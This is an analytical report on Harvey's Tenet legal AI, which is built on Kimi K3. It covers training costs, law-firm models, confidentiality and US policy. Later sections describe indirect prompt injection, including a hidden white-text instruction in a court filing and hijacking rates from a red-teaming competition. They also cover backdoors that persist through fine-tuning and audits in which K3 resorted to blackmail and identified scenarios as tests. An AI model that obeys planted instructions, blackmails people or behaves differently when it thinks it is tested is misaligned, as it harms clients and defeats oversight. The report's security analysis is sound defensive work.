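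Gemini 4 Argon costs 88 times as much to run as Muse Ember. But with an hour of review at $300 included, it costs slightly less per completed task, about $1,150 compared with $1,200, if its two-point lead in pass rate is real. So for a memo that a lawyer will read closely, the most accurate model is generally the better choice. Running costs matter more for work on thousands of documents that no lawyer will read in full.

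### Harvey's training bill

Harvey has not published what it paid to train Tenet, but the cost of the chips can be estimated. Running about 150 Nvidia B300 chips for 60 days takes about 216,000 chip-hours. Fireworks charged $12 per hour for a B300 in July, according to Morph's *Fireworks AI Pricing* (2026), so at that rate the chips would cost about $2.6 million.

Other prices move the estimate in both directions:

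- Narahari (2026), in *B300 Rental Cost in 2026*, uses an August market median of $8.31, or $1.8 million for the whole run.
- Together AI's *Pricing* lists $9.89 for reservations of one to three months, or $2.1 million.
- EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the late-November price at $10.85, or $2.3 million.
- Fireworks now charges $15, or $3.2 million.

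Harvey may well have paid less than any of these amounts, since Fireworks stood to benefit if a well-known customer's model succeeded. The estimate also leaves out the cost of Harvey's researchers, the lawyers who wrote and checked tasks, the data companies and any experiments on other hardware.

If the chips cost $2.6 million, Tenet would have to replace Gemini 4 Argon on about 560,000 tasks to recover that cost, at a saving of $4.63 per task. That is an average of fewer than 200 tasks for each of Harvey's 3,000 customers. If Tenet replaced Muse Ember at its listed cost instead, no number of tasks would recover the money.

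The Next Web says owning the model turns a variable cost into a fixed one. Whether it does depends on how Harvey runs Tenet. If Harvey pays Fireworks by the token, the cost still rises with every task. If it rents dedicated chips, it pays for them even when they are idle. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for K3, and 64 B300s at Fireworks's current price cost about $23,000 a day, about the same as 3,900 tasks at $5.92 each.

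Repeating the training should be much cheaper than the first run. Fireworks also sells training on K3 by the token. At its current rates, generating 9,600 rollouts of 100,000 tokens each would cost about $26,000. Rereading 7 million tokens of earlier text per rollout would add roughly $150,000, and updating the model on 200,000 tokens per rollout about $60,000. The total for one epoch would be roughly $240,000. This estimate is crude, and the service's context limit of 192,000 tokens may be too short for Harvey's longest assignments. Still, the estimate suggests that trial runs, further epochs or idle chips accounted for most of the two-month bill.

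### What Thomson Reuters spent

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research, has published a fuller account of its costs. It built its larger model, Thomson-1.0-Large, on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. According to *Thomson*, the final three-week training run cost less than $450,000 in chips, while the whole development cost about $40 million. The $40 million includes staff, computing, subject experts and outside partners. Most of it went on research, infrastructure and experiments that the company expects to reuse. The technical team had at most three dozen people.

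The $450,000 is not directly comparable with Harvey's estimated $2.6 million. Thomson Reuters had up to 368 B200 chips. If it used all of them for the three weeks, it paid about $2.40 per chip-hour, roughly a quarter of the market price that EconoTimes gives for a B200. Either the final run used fewer chips or the company got a very low rate. At $2.40 per chip-hour, Tenet's chips would have cost about $520,000.

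Thomson Reuters updated all of its model's weights, whereas Harvey trained a LoRA adapter, and it trained the model for tax and journalism as well as law. The model's score on LAB, which Thomson Reuters ran in its own harness, rose from 70.6% to 85.7%. In comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol, legal experts preferred the Thomson Reuters model's answers 57% of the time and Sol's 33% of the time. The model's scores fell slightly elsewhere, from 43.9% to 39.9% in coding and from 76.2% to 73.7% in factuality.

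K3, which had received no training from Thomson Reuters, scored 83.7% on the same LAB test. After years of preparation and a successful training run, Thomson Reuters' Qwen-based model scored only two points higher than K3, which anyone could download. But the Qwen-based model, at 397 billion parameters, is about a seventh of K3's size and should be considerably cheaper to run.

### Three narrower models

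Harvey presented three other trained models alongside Tenet, each for one kind of work. Tenet can pass tasks to them as tools or sub-agents. All three also start from the weights of Chinese models, two from Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and one from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B.

**Merger diligence.** A data room in Harvey's diligence test can contain 5,000 documents and 80 million tokens, far more than any model can process at once. Harvey and the training company Baseten built a harness in which a "root" agent searches the files with Python code, gives batches to sub-agents, and assembles their findings into a memo without reading the whole collection itself. GLM-5.2 met 46.1% of criteria as an untrained root agent and 60.1% after Harvey trained it on its own successful runs, those in which it had covered most of the data room. Before training, the model often stopped early or delegated too little. Afterwards,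 it made more sub-agent calls for larger data rooms, and the correlation between the number of calls and the size of the data room rose from 0.17 to 0.84.

Harvey's *Post-Training RLM Agents for End-to-End M&A Diligence*, a later update, makes the August result look less impressive. The two scores come from a test of 20 data rooms, and on a separate set of 50, the untrained GLM-5.2 scored 65.4%. This shows how much a score depends on the choice of data rooms. It doesn't show that training made the model worse, because the sets differ. The harness also contributed far more than the training, raising the average score of seven models from 23.3% to 62.4%. It cut Claude Opus 5's cost per data room from about $18 to $7, but raised it for the other six models.

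Training did more for a smaller model, Qwen3.5-122B. Harvey trained it with reinforcement learning, using the share of criteria met as the reward, and its score on the 50 data rooms rose from 29.9% to 63.0% in 40 steps. That is close to the score of the much larger GLM-5.2 without this training. The root agent is also the right part to train. It handled only 3.8% of the input tokens when it ran on Opus 5, but swapping the root model changed scores by up to 38 points on average, compared with eight for swapping the sub-agent model.

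**Document tables.** Harvey's Review Table lets a lawyer upload up to 10,000 files and ask the same questions of each. Every cell in the resulting table is a separate call to a model, so one table can require hundreds of thousands of calls. Harvey's *Training Frontier Review Table Models With Applied Compute* gives the reward it used to train GLM-5.2 for this work:

r = b × (0.7 + 0.3 × recall × precision).

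Here b is the lower of two scores, one for the right answer and one for the right format. Recall is the share of the relevant evidence that the model cited, and precision is the share of its citations that support the answer. A wrong answer scores zero, however good its citations are. A correct answer that cites all the relevant evidence but adds four useless citations for every useful one has a precision of 0.2 and scores 0.76. A correct answer that cites half the evidence and has no useless citations scores 0.85.

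The trained model scored 0.903 for answer quality, against 0.867 for Claude Fable 5 and 0.857 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Harvey says the model costs about a tenth as much per cell as the strongest competitors, and 54.8% less than Claude Sonnet 5, which is cheaper than those competitors. Harvey ran every model at its lowest reasoning effort because lawyers won't wait long for a table, and the larger models might have done better with more time. Even so, these results are Harvey's best economic case for training. If the $20,000 contract review that Pereyra mentioned in June cost a tenth as much, the saving would be $18,000.

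**A firm's own knowledge.** A lawyer drafting an unusual clause wants to know whether the firm has done something similar. To test this without client files, *LAB* (Pereyra and Grupen, 2026) describes an invented law firm, Calderwood & Harkness, with 266 matters, 9,288 files and 108 million tokens of documents. An ordinary agent searches this archive from scratch for every question.

Harvey and the startup Engram had Qwen3.8-27B study the archive in advance. The model wrote up to a million tokens of organised notes, and further training stored some of the knowledge in its weights. AI Engineer's *Engram* (2026) explains that the system combines the notes and trained weights with ordinary document search, so it can still open the original file. The trained model used 58% fewer tokens on the tasks it completed. Harvey says the model was competitive with leading models at 90% lower cost per question.

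Those savings don't account for the initial cost of studying the archive. Engram's co-founder Sabri Eyuboglu worked on an earlier academic version of the idea, called Cartridges. Stanford HAI's *Offline Studying Shrinks the Cost of Contextually Aware AI* notes that Cartridges takes more energy at the start but less with each use. If studying an archive cost $10,000 and saved $1 per question, a firm would have to ask 10,000 questions to recover the cost. A large firm might do that in weeks, but a small firm's archive might change before it asked that many.

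### Law firms with their own models

Harvey wants to do this kind of training for individual law firms. Weinberg confirmed trials with firms in June, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Trains Open Source Models To Encode Law Firm Workflows* (2026). Harvey aims to train open-weight models on how a practice group handles complex matters, including its habits with long-standing clients. Pereyra described a system that would work like a senior associate. It would use legal software and sub-agents, and ask a frontier model or a human partner for help when necessary.

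Synthetic data made these trials easier to sell. In the talk published by Sequoia Capital, Pereyra said that firms used to ask for proof before they would share data, but Harvey couldn't produce the proof without the data. Now Harvey can demonstrate the method on an invented data room, and firms ask whether it would work on their own data. Pereyra called some form of continual learning the "endgame", with a firm's system improving after every matter while client information stays protected, but he said this was still an unsolved technical and operational problem.

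These costs favour a supplier such as Harvey. Few law firms could justify a $40 million development programme, but many could pay for a run costing a few hundred thousand dollars if Harvey had already built the tasks, graders and harness. Harvey would first have to settle the licence terms for fine-tuning access. It doesn't appear to have said whether a firm could take its trained weights to another supplier, which would determine how much the firm owned.

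Kirkland & Ellis is prepared to spend more. Bloomberg Government's *Law Firms Capitalize on Internal Data to Stand Out in AI Age* describes an investment of half a billion dollars over three or four years. City AM's *Elite law firm to splash £370m on building own AI tool* reports annual revenue of $10.56 billion, so Kirkland would be spending between 1% and 2% of its revenue each year. The firm's chair wants to spread the "collective intelligence" of its lawyers throughout the firm. Firms that build their own tools expect their data to set them apart, since every competitor can buy the same software. Polsinelli, another American firm, is "not a tech shop", its chief operating officer told Bloomberg Government. It bought Thomson Reuters's assistant and ChatGPT and builds smaller additions around them.

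Artificial Lawyer doubts that most firms have much to protect. Lawyers on the other side of a deal see the finished documents and learn from them, and the experts it consulted could think of little unique work beyond some very obscure tax structures. How a firm works with a particular client may be unique to that firm. Training a model on this would be useful, since a general model can't learn it from public documents, but the advantage is narrower than "owning intelligence" implies.

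### How long an advantage lasts

Harvey has already seen general models overtake its custom case-law model. In his talk at Sequoia's event, Pereyra acknowledged that the next base model used to quickly match whatever post-training had added. He thinks training is worthwhile now because open-weight models such as K3 and GLM-5.2 are strong enough for training to bring them to the frontier on a specific task. This explains how a trained model can catch up with the best general models, but not why it should keep up as they improve.

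Harvey's results since then suggest that the lead is short-lived. In June, Applied Compute announced that its trained GLM-5.1 had outperformed every available model on LAB criteria. By 19 November, 20 general models had exceeded its 12.6% all-pass rate on Vals AI's version of LAB, which uses different tasks. Seven of them also exceeded Tenet's August score, though on the more forgiving revised test.

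Harvey can afford to repeat the training on better base models. Muse Spark Open, for example, completed 25% of LAB tasks before any training by Harvey, and Fireworks charges 43% less per training token for it than for K3. Even at Tenet's estimated $2.6 million, four runs a year would cost less than 3% of the $400 million in recurring revenue that Ambrogi reported in September.

Each run may not gain as much. Harvey is now training GLM-5.3 for merger diligence, and the model's average score during training rose from about 51% to 59% over the first 20 steps. The weaker Qwen model gained 33 points over 40 steps. Harvey attributes the difference to GLM-5.3's higher starting point, which leaves less room for improvement. If that pattern holds, the training will become less valuable as base models improve, even if Harvey repeats it promptly.

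Narrow training can also make a model worse at related tasks. Pereyra warned that a model can do very well on Harvey's benchmarks and then perform badly in a general assistant. Harvey's synthetic data rooms don't match customers' daily work, and a model that excels at diligence may be worse at drafting an email. Harvey can limit the problem by sending each request to a suitable model, but then Tenet has to beat the alternatives on enough requests to justify its upkeep.

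The table model and the firm-knowledge model have better prospects than Tenet. Each table takes hundreds of thousands of calls, so a modest saving per call quickly recovers the cost of training, even if a cheaper general model arrives within the year. Even a more capable general model won't have been trained on a law firm's private archive, though it may need fewer searches to find the same precedent.

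## Client confidentiality and the risks of Chinese weights

As long as Tenet runs on servers that Moonshot AI doesn't control, a law firm that uses it does not send its clients' documents to Moonshot. But running the weights on an American server doesn't change the model's behaviour. The model would keep any political bias, any tendency to follow instructions hidden in documents, and anything a developer had deliberately planted.

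### One contract, two routes

Suppose a lawyer asks legal software to summarize a confidential supply contract. If the software runs K3 through Moonshot's own service, it sends the text to Moonshot's servers. Encryption protects the contract on the way, but the servers must decrypt it before K3 can process it. Moonshot can then read both the contract and the summary, and so can anyone who can compel Moonshot to hand them over.

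Moonshot AI promises developers in *Data processing & security* that it does not train on their inputs or outputs. It also says that it does not persistently store the data "for training purposes", which leaves open whether it keeps some for other reasons, such as detecting abuse. For the company's mainland Chinese service, *Data Usage and Sharing* says that data is stored in mainland China and allows disclosure when the law requires it. The company's *Kimi Terms of Services* directs all other users to a separate site with its own terms, so an American customer's data may be stored elsewhere. Wherever the servers are, the company is in Beijing, and China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to cooperate with state intelligence work.

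With downloaded weights, the contract goes from the law firm to Harvey, then to the company that hosts the model. The host's software uses the weights to summarise the contract. The weights are only grids of numbers and cannot open a network connection, so running a copy sends nothing to Moonshot. The people who could read the contract work for the law firm, Harvey, the host or a data-centre operator that rents machines to the host. American courts can also compel those companies to produce documents.

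Data could still leave in other ways. Model downloads often include code, which could contact an outside server, although a host can inspect that code or write its own, as Fireworks AI does. An agent could also send a document out if its harness gave it email or web access, because the harness runs the commands the model writes. Such a command would fail in a sandbox without an internet connection.

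The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that evaluates AI models, also relies on this separation. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the Chinese model's weights, ran them on its own cloud servers and sent no queries to Z.ai.

The choice of host can also change the model's answers. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared K3 on Moonshot's service with the official weights on servers run by the American company Together AI. In one refusal test, Moonshot's service gave no useful answer to about 70% of the harmless prompts, mainly because a filter returned empty responses. On Together's servers, K3 refused only 4% of those prompts. A filter like Moonshot's could be a serious nuisance to criminal defence lawyers, whose ordinary questions can sound dangerous.

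### Where Tenet runs

Fireworks AI probably hosts Tenet, but neither Fireworks nor Harvey has confirmed this in its account of the training. Fireworks says that a model trained on its platform can go into production there. For unmodified K3, Fireworks advertises US-only servers and no data retention by default. Both may well apply to Tenet too, although a contract could change the retention default.

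Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* does not state where Tenet's servers are, how long data is kept, or which employees or subcontractors may see what customers type. Harvey's assurance that it trained on no customer data does not cover what happens to documents when lawyers use the finished model.

Even if the model's host retains nothing, Harvey or the law firm still has to store the client's documents, because Harvey's product starts each task with the client's files and history already loaded. A firm would need answers about that storage whichever model it used.

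### Political bias

CAISI measured political bias in an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. It asked the model questions in several languages and calculated the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that the answers agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. The result in Chinese was similar to that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

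Two months earlier, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Party narratives as American reference models did. The American models therefore echoed some too, and they may have other political biases that a test built around Chinese talking points would not detect.

Nobody appears to have published a similar test of K3. The government evaluation of K3, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers hacking. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the strongest American models completed 28.5. These results help officials judge what an attacker could do with K3, but they don't measure bias in a law firm's memos.

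This kind of bias has little chance to appear in most contract review. Mayank Upadhyay, head of security and trust at the data company Snowflake, told Semafor something similar about the Chinese models his company hosts. He uses them for data processing he considers "fairly objective" and doesn't ask them cultural questions.

Some legal work involves more sensitive subjects, such as sanctions, forced labour in supply chains or contracts that involve Taiwan. Reviewing a data room full of Chinese-language documents would also require the model to work in Chinese, the language in which CAISI found the most bias. A slanted sentence in a memo is fairly easy to spot, but a lawyer who doesn't read Chinese could easily miss a relevant fact that the model left out.

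Harvey's training could reduce such omissions if its tasks covered these subjects and its rubrics required the missing facts. If few tasks covered these subjects, the training would have done little to change how K3 handles them. The grader probably wouldn't correct the problem by itself, because it was another Moonshot model and checked only what the rubric listed.

### Instructions hidden in documents

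According to 爱范儿's *OpenAI亲儿子反水，认中国模型做「赛博义父」* (2026), a litigant recently hid white text in a court filing to instruct any AI reading it to agree with the litigant's claims. Large blank areas on the printed copy revealed the hidden text.

Legal work is unusually exposed to this kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection or agent hijacking, because lawyers have to read documents from the other side. A model receives its user's request and the documents as one sequence of tokens, and has to learn which parts are instructions to follow. If it follows instructions planted in a document, it can leave a clause out of a summary or, if its tools allow, send files to someone else.

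In its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, NIST reported that agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on leading American models. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away login details.

The best public figures on Kimi's vulnerability to hijacking come from a competition analysed in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. An attempt normally counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and did not reveal it in its final answer. Attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 Thinking in 4.8% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against every model, a point CAISI emphasises in *Insights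 into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

Dziemian and colleagues then ran a selection of the successful attacks against all the models, plus two that had not taken part. The success rates in this test are higher because every attack had already worked at least once.

| Model | Maker's country | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | China | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier | US | 51% |
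| Gemini 2.5 Pro | US | 45% |
| Kimi K2, without reasoning | China | 35% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | US | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | US | 2.5% |

Kimi was much easier to hijack than Claude, but harder to hijack than the models from Amazon and Google near the top of the table. In these results, the maker's country is a poor guide to how easily a model can be hijacked. A smaller test had similar results. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Local Docs (n=50)* (2026), a leaderboard for attacks hidden in local documents, lists success rates of 0% for Claude Opus 4.6, 12% for Kimi K2.5, 30% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 34% for GPT-5.3-Codex. With only 50 cases, each figure is rough.

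The competition made attacks easier than usual because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for a single attempt. But an opponent in a lawsuit can try more than once. If 20 documents each carried an independent attack, the chance of at least one success would be 63% (1 − 0.952²⁰) at a 4.8% success rate and about 10% at a 0.5% rate. Attacks by the same author probably succeed or fail together more often than this calculation assumes.

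CAISI's July 2026 test is closer to an office setting. It gives an agent a simulated workspace and hides malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents. CAISI used one set of cases to choose the most effective of 31 public attacks for each combination of model, attacker's goal and hiding place, then ran the final test on separate cases. No public attack succeeded against GLM-5.2, the model Harvey trained for document tables and merger diligence. When an automated system kept generating new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones.

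CAISI ran Kimi K2.6, one of the models in the comparison group, with no protection beyond its own training, while the closed models had their developers' extra safeguards switched on. The comparison is realistic for a company that uses the downloaded weights as they are, but a host could narrow the gap by adding its own filters.

A Just Security commentary on Chinese AI argues that no Chinese model would come close to passing a standard that covered hijacking, planted behaviour and ideological bias. The results on hijacking are too mixed to support such a broad claim, and some American models would also fail a strict standard. There still seems to be no published hijacking rate for K3.

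Tenet's training may have done little to fix this weakness. The agents were directly trained to resist hostile instructions only if some files contained them and the grader penalized agents for obeying. Harvey invents its own training documents, so it could add such cases fairly easily, but its post does not mention any.

### Deliberately planted behaviour

A developer could also train a model to have a backdoor, meaning that it behaves normally until it receives a particular signal and then does something harmful. Someone who tampered with the training data could plant one without the developer's knowledge. There appears to be no public evidence that K3 contains a backdoor, so this is only a possible risk for Tenet.

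Researchers have planted backdoors in models to study them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists experiments on Chinese models such as Qwen and on American open-weight models including Google's Gemma, Microsoft's Phi and OpenAI's gpt-oss, so the technique works on weights from either country. Outsiders can examine open weights for signs of tampering, which they can't do with a closed model, but current scanning tools catch only some cases. Ordinary benchmarks are even less likely to reveal a backdoor, because a backdoored model can still score well on them.

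Harvey's further training may not fully erase any behaviour planted earlier in Kimi K3. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied three coding models, with 3 to 30 billion parameters, that had been given a planted behaviour triggered by a signal. At first, the behaviour appeared every time the signal did. Supervised training on good examples of ordinary work cut that to between 7% and 20% of the time, and reinforcement learning afterwards left the rates almost unchanged. Much more of the behaviour survived when the researchers prepared it to withstand later training.

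*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that common kinds of planted behaviour lost 50% to 70% of their effect over several rounds of further training. Training methods that help a model retain its earlier skills also helped the planted behaviour survive.

Harvey describes only reinforcement learning for Tenet, which made little difference to backdoors in Zhan and colleagues' experiments. This is plausibly because reinforcement learning discourages what an agent does during its attempts, so if the signal never appears in the training files, the grader has nothing to penalise. K3 is about a hundred times larger than the largest model in that study, and Harvey trained an adapter, so the study's percentages may not apply to Tenet. Still, customers have little assurance that Harvey's training would have removed a backdoor if K3 had one.

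Limiting what the agent can do is a better protection. A law firm can block outside connections and have separate software record every file the agent changes and every tool it uses. That would stop or expose attempts to send out client files. It would not catch a memo that omitted a damaging clause, so a lawyer or a model from another maker would still need to check important work. These precautions work equally well against instructions hidden in documents, which are a more immediate problem because anyone who can send the firm a document can try them.

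### What Harvey has tested

Harvey's launch post reports no test of Tenet for political bias, hijacking or safety in general. All its published results concern the quality and cost of legal work. Harvey thanks its security team for helping connect the research to the product, so the team may have run private tests, but customers can't judge those from the post.

Tests of unmodified K3 are a poor substitute for tests of Harvey's model, because K3's behaviour depends heavily on how a company runs it. In Agarwal's one-person audit, K3 resorted to blackmail in 4% of runs of a fictional scenario on Moonshot's service with reasoning on. With the weights on Together's servers and reasoning off, it did so in 22% or 26% of runs, depending on the grading method. GPT-4o resorted to blackmail in 13% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 98%. On a test of honesty under pressure, K3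 scored 0.94 in the Moonshot setup and 0.51 in the Together setup.

Agarwal changed the host, the filter and the reasoning setting together, so the audit can't show which mattered most. Tenet probably runs with reasoning on and without Moonshot's filter, a combination the audit did not cover. K3's reasoning also often identified the scenarios as tests. The model may behave differently with a real client's files, which makes good audit results less reassuring.

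### What lawyers owe their clients

American lawyers follow state rules, most of which resemble the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Rule 1.6 requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access to client information. Rules 5.1 and 5.3 make senior lawyers responsible for supervising their colleagues and outside suppliers. In July 2024, the association's Formal Opinion 512 explained how these duties apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but state regulators can draw on it.

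Opinion 512 requires lawyers to understand how a tool will use client information, either by reading its terms or by consulting someone who has. They also need a client's informed consent before entering that information into a "self-learning" tool that might later reveal it to others, and a standard sentence in an engagement letter is not enough. If Tenet doesn't learn from customers' documents, the consent requirement should not apply to it.

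It could well apply to the custom models that Harvey hopes to train on law firms' own work. Opinion 512 also warns of disclosure inside a firm. A model trained on one client's acquisition could reveal details to lawyers at the firm who advise a competitor and have deliberately been kept off the deal. American weights would carry the same risk.

Opinion 512 sets no separate rule for models from a particular country, but the location of a service can matter. In a 2008 opinion on outsourcing, Formal Opinion 08-451, the association told lawyers to consider whether authorities in a supplier's country could seize documents despite client confidentiality. Sending a contract to a company in Beijing raises that question, but running Chinese weights on an American host does not raise it in the same way, because the weights' developer never receives the contract. The model's origin is still relevant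 to supervision, since a lawyer who knows how Kimi K2 Thinking answered in Chinese has a reason to check similar work from Tenet more closely.

Under Opinion 512, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate does not necessarily have to read the rest. Sampling is a sensible way to estimate ordinary errors, but it offers much less protection against an opponent who has hidden instructions in a single document, because that document probably won't be in the sample.

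Clients can set stricter terms than the professional rules do. Lawyers have to answer honestly if a client asks whether they used AI. Many companies also give their outside lawyers written guidelines, which could forbid Chinese models even on American servers. Harvey already works with several model makers, so it could presumably use another model for a client that did this.

Semafor took Harvey's launch as a sign that American lawyers had become comfortable with Chinese AI, but quoted no lawyer who said so. The Next Web was more wary and asked whom a law firm is really dealing with when privileged work depends on Chinese weights, but it didn't quote a law firm or client either. Both articles are therefore better evidence of Harvey's willingness to offer such a model than of law firms' willingness to use it.

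## US government pressure on Moonshot and its users

In early December 2026, no US rule appeared to stop American companies from using Kimi K3, or Harvey from running Tenet. But the government had accused Moonshot of using banned chips and copying an American model. It had also restricted the computing that Chinese companies can rent abroad and ordered civilian agencies to remove products from another Chinese developer, DeepSeek. How any further step would affect Harvey depends on whether it targets Moonshot, the companies that host K3 or the companies that use it.

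### The accusations of July 2026

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the accusations in a post on X that Bloomberg reported on 22 July, six days after K3's launch. *White House* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as writing that Moonshot "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The US bars the sale of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the GB300, to Chinese companies. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, or training on its outputs. He said Moonshot had an internal platform that switched between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection.

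If Moonshot obtained GB300 servers through an intermediary, someone very probably broke the export ban. The law on renting time in a Thai data centre was less clear, and the Commerce Department did not write a rule against large-scale rental until November. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to that rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), calls the department's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements "significant but contestable". Kratsios wrote only that Moonshot had "likely" used the chips for training.

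According to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), he distinguished legitimate distillation, which he considered fair, from covert copying. American companies' terms of service forbid such copying, but a breach of contract is not automatically theft of trade secrets.

The dates limit how much of K3 could have come from Fable. Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use on 9 June, 37 days before Moonshot opened K3 to customers. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stages of post-training, but could hardly have used them in the much longer initial training that gave K3 most of its knowledge. Good examples collected over a few weeks can still considerably improve how well a model works as an agent, so the accusation remains plausible and could be commercially important.

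Moonshot has denied the distillation allegation. As of late July, neither it nor Nvidia had publicly addressed the chip allegation, according to the commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued at the time that the US should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it. PBS News reported that on 3 December he told a Senate hearing he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company, according to Newsweek. His testimony makes smuggling in general more credible but does not establish which chips trained K3.

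### The September advisory

The distillation charge has gained more official support since July. In September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies state as fact that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3, and GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2. They list 18 American models that they say Moonshot used to improve its own models' software engineering, mathematics and training methods.

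Three agencies with access to intelligence and to the American companies' records are a stronger source than one official's post. But the agencies do not say how much Fable data Moonshot took or how much K3 improved as a result. Their figure of billions of tokens over millions of requests covers six Chinese companies together. One of the 18 models is gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI offers for download, so its presence on the list is weak evidence of theft.

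The advisory lists legal skills among the things DeepSeek copied, but not among those Moonshot copied. K3 could still have learned some of its legal ability from Claude, since general skills such as using tools and following long instructions also help with contracts.

The agencies' three immediate recommendations are for American AI companies to detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share information with one another. None of them obliges Harvey to do anything. However, the agencies also accuse Alibaba and Z.ai, whose weights Harvey used for its three narrower models. A client that objected to Tenet because of the advisory would have the same objection to all four of Harvey's August models.

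### What is in force and what is not

The most direct new restriction on Moonshot is the Commerce Department's rule on remote computing, which took effect on 19 November. The rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China.

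The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance at one data centre or several linked ones. A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An Nvidia B200 does 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second and scores

2,250 × 16 = 36,000,

so the threshold is about 333 of these chips. If K3 took roughly 10²⁵ operations to train, 333 B200s at 30% of peak speed would need about 17 months to train it. A run the size of Tenet's, on about 150 newer chips, would probably fit under the threshold. The rule should therefore make it much harder for Moonshot to train a large new model on rented chips abroad, and barely affect smaller rounds of post-training.

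Data centres that already provide this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American-owned recipients. The department is taking comments until 19 January and could still change the rule. It also withdrew an unenforced export classification for model weights, so the new controls cover computing but not the weights that companies download.

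Other measures are in force against other Chinese companies, or have only been under discussion:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Likely effect on Tenet |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for large-scale remote computing | In force | None now; may slow later Kimi models |
| Advisory on distillation | Published, not binding | None in law; may worry clients |
| Ban on federal civilian purchases | In force for DeepSeek, not Moonshot | Would exclude Tenet from those agencies |
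| Trade-secret sanctions | In force for five other Chinese companies | Would block payments to Moonshot |
| Entity List | Discussed for Moonshot; Z.ai already listed | Small |
| Liability for American hosts | Discussed | Could raise the price of hosting or end it |
| General ban on Chinese models | Discussed | Could end commercial use |

In *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), Global Times cites an Axios report of 20 July that parts of the administration had tried to create de facto bans on foreign open models before K3, and that K3 had revived the effort. More than four months later, no such ban appears to have followed.

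An interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration delayed the step to avoid friction with Beijing, Stan (2026) reported in June in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

### Letters to American users

Two House committees, the Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, have pressured American companies that use Chinese models. In April 2026 they opened a joint investigation and wrote to Airbnb, which runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support. Over seven months they requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and reviewed internal evaluation records, according to the report the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published on 20 November.

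Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb told investigators it ran the models on American servers and had paid no Chinese developer. The committees accepted that hosting in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation of lawbreaking against the three companies in the portions of the report it reviewed. Airbnb seems to have suffered no legal penalty, but it had to spend months answering questions and then appeared in a report that compared Chinese AI to Huawei.

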